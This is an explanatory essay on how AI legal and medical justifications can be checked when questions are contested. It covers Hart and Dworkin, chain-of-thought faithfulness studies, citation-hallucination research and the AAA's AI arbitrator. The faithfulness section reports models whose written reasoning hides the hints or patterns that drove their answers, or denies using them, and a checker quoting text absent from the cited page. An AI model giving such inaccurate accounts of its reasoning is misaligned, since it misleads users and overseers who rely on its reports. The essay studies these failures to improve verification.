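# Making AI justifications checkable where there is no agreed right answer

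## What can be checked when there is no agreed answer

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for legal analyses, medical advice, policy proposals and moral judgments, and the systems give reasons for their conclusions. Readers in some fields now treat those reasons as evidence for a diagnosis or a legal decision, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). But many of these requests raise contested questions, on which competent, informed people disagree and which no accepted method can settle. People can still test parts of the reasoning, and lawyers, doctors, philosophers and computer scientists have developed quite different ways to do so.

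A contested question has no ground truth, meaning an answer that holds independently of the system and its judges and against which someone can score an output. A programmer can check a sorting function with a unit test, a few lines of code that run the function on a sample list and compare the result with the correct order. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, points out that people can often prepare an answer key or test cases in advance, after which checking any one answer takes almost no effort. The first property it lists for an easily verifiable task is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". Only parts of a legal opinion have that property. Someone can check whether the statute it cites exists and whether it gives the correct appeal deadline.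 But the client is usually paying for a judgment about how a court ought to read the statute, and there is no answer key for that judgment.

A justification is the set of reasons and sources an AI system offers for a conclusion, whether or not they caused the conclusion. Part of a justification is checkable when someone other than its author can test it with a known or measurable chance of finding an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organizer reviewing a conference schedule that supposedly contains no clashes. Suppose the schedule must meet 50 requirements, and the organizer picks one at random to check against the room and speaker records. A faulty schedule then has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing the check, however well the AI system defends it. Asking the system to clarify its plan may help the organizer decide what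 to check next, but it has no known or measurable chance of finding an error, so Zhang and colleagues do not count it as evidence.

Experimenters can sometimes measure the rate when nobody can calculate it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a score for how well a reader who sees a model's justification can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Neither rewording the justification nor having the model express its confidence more accurately raised the score. The two methods that did raise it both added information missing from the original justification. The measurement needs questions with known answers, though, so anyone who wants a figure for contested questions has to use one measured on easier questions and assume that it still applies.

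### Why an answer key may be missing

Sometimes an answer can be found, but finding it is expensive or slow. For years doctors could not say with confidence whether a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, would prevent a first heart attack in a healthy 75-year-old, because the major trials had included too few older people (LabOnline, *Statins reduce heart attack and stroke risk in older people*). The STAREE trial tested statins in nearly 10,000 participants (Reshef, 2026, *Should adults over 70 take statins?*). Over a median of 5.9 years, people on the drug had a 30% lower risk of a major cardiovascular event than people on placebo (The Medical Letter, 2026, *In Brief*). Anyone can now check what an AI system advised on that point in 2024 against this result.

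In other cases a fact exists, but experts still dispute it. For example, a particular rise in the minimum wage either cost jobs in a region or did not. Economists cannot observe the same region without the rise, and those who choose different regions for comparison get different estimates, so waiting longer may not do much to settle the dispute.

In law, a question can stay open even when all the facts are known. For example, a bylaw bans vehicles from a park and someone rides in on an electric scooter. Everyone may agree about the scooter's weight, speed and motor and still not know whether the ban covers it, because the rule doesn't settle the case.

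Other disagreements are conflicts of value. For example, a hospital may have one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. One would probably gain more years of life from it, but the other is sicker and has waited longer. The doctors agree on both prognoses but disagree about who should have the bed, and more accurate prognoses would not resolve their disagreement.

Real questions tend to mix matters of fact with matters of value. Gesund.at's *Primärprävention jenseits der 70* (2026) reports that the STAREE trial found no evidence that statins reduced dementia, disability or overall mortality. A woman of 75 now has a fairly good answer about heart attacks, but the trial could not settle whether that benefit is worth a daily pill to her.

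### Hart's park and Dworkin's Sunday contract

The park example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the park. It plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. Deduction cannot decide a penumbral case, because the disputed step is whether the word applies. An argument that an aeroplane is not a vehicle for the purposes of this rule must therefore be "sound or rational without being logically conclusive".

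Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains why better drafting would not remove it. Canons of interpretation also consist of general words, so they need interpreting too. More fundamentally, legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully made up their minds. The legislators who chose quiet over cars never considered an electric toy car, so whoever decides that case has to choose for them between quiet and the pleasure of the children who drive one.

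Even a rule's core cases are less clear than they look. Schauer (2008), in the *New York University Law Review*, recalls how Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller responded to Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. Fuller asked about a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, so a checker who verified only that the word fits the object would pass an argument for banning the memorial without asking what the rule was for.

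Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that hard cases can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community divides over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilege. Many people would infer that the question has no right answer. Dworkin traces this inference to what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim cannot be true if it cannot be demonstrated to every rational person once all the hard facts are known. He responds with a game in which people argue about David Copperfield beyond what Dickens wrote. A player may assert that David had some trait if the novel makes better sense with it than without it. The players often agree and can rank one another's arguments, even though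 nobody can force a determined opponent to concede. Some questions in the game, such as David's blood type, have no answer.

Dworkin thinks that law works much like the game. He holds that a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. One justification is better than another if it fits more of the settled law or, when two fit equally well, if it is better as political morality. He expects ties on fit to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a developed legal system. He admits that lawyers with different moral theories will apply the moral test differently, and a sceptic about morality will say that it adds nothing.

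What a passed check shows depends on whether Dworkin or Hart is right. Suppose an AI system's opinion that the Sunday contract is valid persuades seven of ten judges. If Dworkin is right, the judges' votes are noisy measurements of a fact, and it makes sense to look for a more accurate panel. If Hart is right about this contract, the votes record how seven people would exercise a choice that the law left open, and a better panel could show only that the choice was well reasoned. Dworkin's account also requires a more demanding check. Because it treats a legal claim as true when the case for it is better than the case against it, finding no fault in the argument for validity is not enough. Someone also has to build the best argument against validity and compare the two.

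Neither Hart's view nor Dworkin's gives a checker a right answer to compare against. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees, known as soundness and completeness, to statements with a definite truth value. On Hart's view, the question about the Sunday contract has no such value, so the guarantees don't cover it. On Dworkin's view it does, but a checker would still need a test with a known chance of exposing the wrong answer, and nobody has one. Courts still have to rule, since, as Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a judge may not leave a question open as a scholar may.

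*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't depend on settling philosophical disputes first. A language model translates legal texts into a formal language, and a separate program verifies the result. For a deadline or a tax computation, the program certifies that the answer follows from the formalized rules. For a question of reasonableness or proportionality, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step and that the links between steps are valid, so people may still reject the premises. The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes. A Catala rule can return a value, an error when two exceptions conflict, or a different error when nothing applies, so a reader can use the errors to see where the statute doesn't determine an answer.

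The set of cases with a settled answer can change. Heydari and Leowald borrow an account of precedent from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has banned mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, and has held that this outweighs their recreational use. The next judge must also ban a motorized scooter that is just as fast and dangerous, but can decide either way on an ambulance, because it involves a reason that no court has weighed.

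### One piece of advice in five parts

Take an invented tenant, under an invented statute, who asks an AI system about a broken boiler and gets this reply:

> You may withhold rent. Section 12 of the Housing Act allows a tenant to do this if the home is unfit to live in and the landlord has had written notice and a reasonable time to repair it. You have had no heating for five weeks in winter and have emailed three times, so you meet the conditions. Your health matters more than a month or two of the landlord's income.

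For testing, the reply can be divided into its sources, its inferences, the considerations it omits, the weights it gives to competing values, and its conclusion. Lawyers often set out such reasoning under the headings of issue, rule, application and conclusion, which Linna and Linna use as their framework. The first split is more useful for testing because the lawyers' headings do not prompt anyone to ask what the advice leaves out or how it weighs one interest against another.

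The source is Section 12, which almost anyone with access to the statute book can check. A program can confirm that the section exists, but a person or a more capable program has to read it to establish citation support, meaning that the passage backs the claim attached to it. Citations go wrong at several levels, and errors of timing are easy to miss. Linna and Linna stress that the relevant version is the one in force when the events took place.

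Checking the inferences requires a lawyer. Even if everything the reply states is true, its conclusion relies on three unsupported steps: that a home without heating is unfit, that an email is written notice, and that five weeks is longer than a reasonable time. A housing regulation might settle the first two. The third depends on "reasonable", a word legislators use to leave the decision to courts, so a lawyer can say only whether that step is defensible.

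Omissions are harder to check, because every sentence in the reply could be true and the advice still ruinous. For example, the reply might leave out that the Act makes the tenant pay withheld rent into a separate account, or that the landlord can start eviction proceedings after one missed payment, which the tenant would have to fight before a judge considered the boiler. The landlord's lawyer has a strong motive to find such gaps. Housing advisers could also write a rubric in advance, listing what any competent answer should cover. To test a reviewer, a researcher can delete points from complete memos and measure how many of the deletions the reviewer notices (recall) and how often the reviewer reports a gap in a complete memo (the false positive rate). These figures cover only omissions that somebody had already thought of.

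There is no agreed weight for a tenant's health against a landlord's income, but we can test whether the system applies the same weight when the person asking is a landlord with a mortgage and a sick child. We can also test how far the weight would have to shift before the advice changed. If a slight shift would reverse the advice, the system should tell the tenant, because she is the one who knows how much risk of eviction she can bear. Tenants and landlords can each say whether they would accept the trade-off as stated in the reply.

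The conclusion, "you may withhold rent", remains to be checked. A court might eventually rule on it, providing a late answer as in the statin example, though in Hart's view a ruling about "reasonable time" partly creates the answer it gives. Meanwhile, several housing lawyers can answer the question independently, and inter-rater agreement measures how closely their answers match. If they split evenly, an unqualified "you may" misstates the tenant's position even if a court later sides with her.

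### Checkable without being faithful

These tests don't measure faithfulness, the degree to which a stated justification reflects how the system actually reached its conclusion. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalizing, in 2020, the difference between a faithful explanation and one that is merely plausible to human readers. A justification can be checked whether or not it is faithful, because the checker compares it with something outside the system. Whether Section 12 permits withholding doesn't depend on what happened inside the model, just as a judge can test a barrister's argument without knowing what the barrister believes. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of checking "verifiability without transparency".

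There is plenty of evidence that the reasoning a model gives can differ from what produced its answer. Much of it concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brings this evidence together. In one experiment, researchers rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct choice was always in the same position. Models came to favour that position, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint while demonstrably using one.

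Those two models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues repeat a warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, though that work tested only one kind of hint. Even so, many researchers seem to take faithfulness for granted. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of a model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

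Suppose the tenant had opened with "I'm pretty sure I can stop paying", and that this sentence influenced the system's yes more than Section 12 did. The argument from Section 12 may still be sound, but it no longer predicts what the system will do next. A landlord who writes "I'm pretty sure she can't" may get the opposite advice, just as well cited. With an arithmetic problem, a misleading hint produces a wrong number, which anyone can catch with the answer key. A contested question has respectable material on both sides, so both replies can pass every check on their content even when the user's own opinion determined the advice. An engineer who corrects the stated reason may also be correcting something that had no effect. If the tenant's surname had changed the answer, nothing in the text would show it.

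Testing for faithfulness means changing the input. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes one method, which is to alter the factor given as decisive in the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if the decisive factor was five weeks without heating, changing it to two days should produce different advice.

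Another approach is to derive the decision from the justification. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal constraints, and a logic solver uses them to determine eligibility. Changing the conditions that VERDICT identifies as pivotal reverses the decision every time. This guarantee covers only the formal version. The language model may have mistranslated the original documents, and a human reader has to compare them with the constraints to catch such errors.

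Most methods in practical use test the content of a justification but not its causes. Citation checking tests whether each cited source exists and supports the claim. Argument mapping diagrams premises, objections and conclusions so that a reader or a program can trace which claims depend on which. In adversarial review, a second party, human or machine, looks for errors and omissions, sometimes by arguing the opposite side. Disagreement elicitation presents the reasons to people with opposing views and records which ones each person accepts.

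## Checking legal citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and, without checking its sources, filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in the lawyers' filings and seven of misrepresented case law.

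Charlotin's database includes a decision when the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. It also includes a few decisions in which the suspected AI use was never confirmed. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in May 2025, about a month after Charlotin started the database. A year later Charlotin's page showed 1,455, and by 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

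Charlotin has logged new cases more slowly this year, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools. The slowdown may well be real, but the count covers only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about. Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones, because somebody has to read the case to notice the error, whereas a clerk can discover an invented case by failing to find it. Even so, when Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, looked at Charlotin's database in October, 933 of its 2,203 matters involved a real authority (a source of law) cited for something it does not support.

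### What courts ask of filers

Judges have mostly responded with penalties. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the papers contained 23 fake citations. Counsel pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court imposed a $5,000 sanction, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a more lenient appeals court, whose majority declined to sanction a creditor's lawyer for citation errors. Judge Hamilton, who dissented, thought the errors had made the court's work harder than it should have been.

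Some states are also writing the duty to check into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a similar requirement for lawyers. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings (the points of law that courts decided) are genuine.

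The wording of these rules affects how much lawyers must check. They can confirm that a case exists with a database lookup, but they have to read the case to vouch for its holding. The federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* (2026) required the more demanding check. According to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*, the court held that lawyers must verify both "the citations and propositions" they submit, whatever tools they use.

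These rules mainly determine who is to blame when nobody has checked a citation. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum that would go further and require filers to attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite. This would save the judge a search. But the lawyers in *Mata* also produced copies of their made-up cases, so someone would still have to compare the attachment with an independent record.

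### Five ways a citation can be wrong

An American case citation contains several checkable claims. For example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to a case in volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The opinion starts on page 762, the cited passage is on page 767, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors found in real filings into five types, which differ in how much material a checker has to consult.

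A cited case may not exist. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. A checker needs only an index to catch this, such as CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. By comparing both the case name and the number with the index, the checker can also catch a name that doesn't match its number. For example, a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

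A citation can name the right case but point to a page about something else. To catch this, a checker has to open the cited page in an edition that shows the official page numbers, which many free copies lack. To catch an altered quotation, the checker has to search the full text of the opinion. One plaintiff quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* about courts' "inherent power to police themselves", but the sentence is not in the decision.

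A misstated holding takes the most work to catch. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a defamation plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from. The case is real, but it contains nothing on identifying the speaker's words. Someone has to read the opinion and decide what it stands for to find the error. A checker can use the published record as ground truth for whether a case exists or a quotation is accurate, but may need legal judgment to decide whether an opinion supports a claim.

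A bad correction can make an error harder to detect. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, so a search for quoted text would have found nothing wrong with the new version. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

### How many errors an AI agent finds

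Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models still invent cases. They worked backwards from filings in which courts had found fake citations to write 92 prompts that could have produced such documents, and gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as fake if no such case existed or if its name and number did not match. The share of fake citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

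To measure detection, the group built LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT could have written them, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements by AI models of what a real case held. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

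Their checker is an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as looking up a citation, opening an opinion or searching its text. The agent keeps a written list of every case, quotation and holding in the excerpt. It marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending, updates the list after every action, and must finish within 30 steps. The researchers ran it with several models on 390 excerpts held back for testing. The table gives recall, the share of real errors caught, for three of the models. Qwen3-8B is a small open model.

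| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The perfect scores for invented cases probably overstate the checkers' ability, because the planted fakes cite series of law reports that do not exist. An invented case with a plausible reference would be harder to detect. The paper concludes that misstated holdings are the hardest errors to detect, but by these figures wrong page numbers were harder for most models. Part of the difficulty was getting the page numbers, which for many cases only Westlaw and its competitor LexisNexis show. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

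The paper's two headline results, 55.0% and 68.8%, are F1 scores for different systems. An F1 score combines recall, the share of errors found, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really contain an error, and it is low if either of them is low. GPT-5, running in the researchers' own agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one, so its F1 score was 55.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but its precision of 76.1% gave it the higher F1 score of 68.8%. A lawyer who is most worried about missing an error, and doesn't mind checking many passages that turn out to be sound, might still prefer the GPT-5 agent.

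Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 25.0%. These gaps are a particular problem for people without a lawyer, who are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have a Westlaw subscription. In Canada, the free public database CanLII holds almost all recent judgments, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

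The agent found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made before chatbots existed, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. It is less clear how well it would handle a whole brief. The median test excerpt has two citations, and GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than a thousand citations.

### The right case and the wrong page

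Models also overlook wrong pages when given the text, so missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, and asked whether the source supported the claim. Verma corrupted genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited nearby in the same document, or changing only the page number.

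The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74–93% of the substitutes taken from the same document, which Verma could test only in court opinions. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims than opinions, so a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this.

In one error that GPT-5 missed, the passage quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the corrupted citation points to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it by quoting a sentence about context that is not on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed, its explanation similarly described something as expressly stated on the page when it was not. So the checker's justification needs checking too, and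 a lawyer who reads it instead of the page could become more confident in a bad citation.

Some of these misses look avoidable without a better model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A text search could have caught many of them, although lawyers often alter quotations with brackets and ellipses, which makes exact matching unreliable.

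Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 60.6%, but also flagged 34.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged only 4.1% of the sound citations. Across all 14 configurations, the false positive rate ranged from 4% to 44% on opinions and from 5% to 52% on briefs. These rates may be slightly too high, because Verma assumed that every original citation was sound, and Liu and colleagues' agent found that human lawyers make mistakes too.

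Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a page just because it covers the right topic. On court opinions, recall for wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the false positive rate also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Most models therefore caught some of the additional wrong pages by flagging more pages overall, including correct ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with recall rising by 15 points and the false positive rate by only one.

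### Fewer invented sources, many misused ones

The change from invented to misused sources began when companies connected language models to legal databases. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested these commercial research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, in a 2025 article that Demir and UNC Law Library both cite. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with 58% or more for general-purpose models in an earlier evaluation. A search engine gives the model real cases to cite, but the model can still cite one for a claim that the case does not support. The products tested are now out of date, but people still seem to trust such tools without checking them. In a case from October 2026, the person who wrote several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

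More recent tests show that the best models now rarely invent citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. The best of them almost never cited a nonexistent section, even when answering from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited. Some small models rarely used the tool and still invented sections, in some cases a fifth or more of those they cited.

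In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of 5,140 citations from 15 models pointed to a law that did not exist, but another 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and the weakest model got 23.1% right. An AI judge classified the citations. A team of three legal experts then checked a sample by hand and agreed with the AI judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation. Both of these tests mainly concern legislation, which is a far smaller body of text than American case law and comes in short numbered provisions, so citations to it are probably easier to check.

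When an American court cites a case, it often adds a short summary of the holding in parentheses, and a wrong summary can bring a misused source into the argument. Demir removed the summary from 5,314 passages and asked models to pick the right one from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, the list had a similar summary from another case instead of the right one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still chose a summary in 38% to 86% of those passages, depending on the model. Most of them were small 2026 models on a low reasoning setting, and larger ones may well do better.

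Jev, a different kind of model, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong summary in only 30% of those passages, but it rejected 26% of the lists that did contain the right answer, compared with less than 8% for the language models. Demir combined the two kinds of model by accepting the most accurate language model's answer only when a probability model agreed. This halved the language model's wrong citations, but a person had to review the passages on which the two disagreed.

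### Forty citations, two wrong pages

Suppose a brief contains 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page. A checker that performs about as well as GPT-5.4 did with extended reasoning on Verma's court opinions will catch 60% of wrong pages and flag 13% of sound citations. On average, it will catch 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 errors and flag 38 × 0.13 = 4.9 sound citations, so only about one of the six flags the lawyer sees will mark a real mistake.

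The checker is still useful, because the lawyer opens six pages instead of 40 and will probably find an error. But the 34 or so unflagged citations contain 0.8 errors on average. If the checker catches each error independently, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one (1 − 0.6²). A brief with no errors would also get about five flags, so the number of flags by itself is a poor measure of how careful the author was.

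Opus 4.6 with Verma's stricter prompt had a recall of 51.5% and a false positive rate of 5.1%. On the same brief, it would catch one error and flag two sound citations. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to file a bad citation than to check a sound one unnecessarily. Demir knew of no measurement of this for legal research and tried weights of one, five and ten.

### If every citation passes

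Even a checker that makes no mistakes can miss a relevant decision that a brief leaves out. For example, a brief for the tenant with the broken boiler might cite a real case in which a court let a tenant withhold rent after a flood, and get the name, page, quotation and holding right. Suppose a higher court later refused to let another tenant withhold rent over a lack of heating, and the brief doesn't mention that decision. The checker would still pass the brief, because it checks only the cases the brief cites.

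The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. Finding that authority takes a fresh search. Courts may also be starting to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. Verma points to *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California appeals court declined to order a lawyer who had filed fabricated citations to pay the other side, because that side had not alerted the court to them.

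Even a case that says exactly what the brief claims may carry little weight. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute cannot support the same kind of claim, and that much also depends on the jurisdiction and the date. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether a higher court has overturned it. Commercial publishers sell citators, and Free Law Project is building a free one. But no database can detect that a brief is badly argued. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

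A brief can report the flood case accurately and still apply it too broadly, because a broken boiler may not be enough like a flood. Legal arguments often work by analogy, and a word like "unfit" is open-ended, so the earlier ruling may not settle how broadly the word applies. Verma's test treats support as yes or no, though Verma acknowledges that lawyers also weigh how closely the facts match and whether the earlier decision binds the court.

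Lawyers disagree even on the yes-or-no question. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge samples of the citations without seeing the expected answers. All three judged the same ten citations from court opinions and agreed on nine. They also judged the same ten from briefs and agreed on eight. One analyst gave the expected answer for 96% of the citations from opinions, and another for only 77%. The lowest figure for briefs was 70%. Each analyst saw only 23 citations of each kind, so these percentages are rough. Still, some of the models' apparent mistakes may be answers that a competent lawyer would defend. Those citations have no agreed error for the checker to catch, so a lawyer would learn more from seeing the claim next to the cited page than from a flag.

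## AI arbitrators and judges in disputed legal cases

Some AI systems now draft legal decisions as well as legal arguments. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution in the United States, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private arbitrator decide their case, and courts normally enforce the decision, which is called an award. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had previously used an AI tool to generate awards.

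The tool handles only two-party disputes argued on documents, without witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator signs every award. AAA trained the tool on past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The awards came from about 1,400 documents-only cases, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025).

### From submissions to a signed award

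Suppose a subcontractor claims $30,000 for digging extra drains. The contract allows extra payment only for changes ordered in writing, and the owner's site manager had texted "go ahead". Competent lawyers could disagree about whether that text is a written order.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files a statement with evidence and legal authority, the owner has ten business days to respond, and the subcontractor can then reply. Each side has a motive to expose the other's errors, such as an inflated invoice or a citation to an invented case. But the AI system and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit. If neither side mentions that the site manager had approved earlier changes by text, they cannot take it into account. If the owner files nothing, the case still goes ahead, and nobody challenges the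 subcontractor's account.

The AI system summarizes each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then summarizes the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on that too. If the system has overlooked the text message, the subcontractor will probably notice. The subcontractor is less likely to report mistakes in its own favour, so the owner has to find those. If both sides accept a summary, that shows the system has described their arguments correctly, but it could still weigh them badly.

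According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's guide to the process, the parties see nothing from this point until the final award. The AI system analyses the key issues, takes feedback from the human arbitrator and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can check these reasons for errors, such as a precedent that may not exist or damages that may not add up. However, the draft gives reasons for only one outcome. If the AI system concludes that a text message is not a written order, the arbitrator has to build the best case for the opposite reading from the parties' submissions. The losing party would be willing to make that case, but doesn't know it is needed because it hasn't seen the draft.

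The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and is responsible for catching the AI system's errors and for the award they sign. An attentive arbitrator could in principle catch any error that the file reveals, including a poor judgment about the text message. But the arbitrator learns about the dispute through the system's summaries and list of issues, and the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. To learn how many errors arbitrators catch, AAA would have to plant some in draft awards and count how many are found, much as Liu and colleagues did with legal briefs.

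After the arbitrator signs, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The subcontractor could get a wrong total fixed, but not a wrong reading of the contract.

AAA's AI arbitrator had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) likewise found many lawyers reluctant to try it. There seems to have been no public report of an award since then, but AAA keeps its cases confidential, so there may have been one. AAA's figures of 20–25% faster resolution and at least 35% lower costs come from early testing. The speed figure also fits poorly with another AAA projection, reported in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead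 of 60 to 75, a time saving of 40% or more.

### Twenty AI judges and four advocates

An arbitrator who reviews a single draft from an AI system can't tell whether a better lawyer for the losing side would have changed the system's decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this on 20 AI judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They first reported the experiment in April 2026 and have since extended it.

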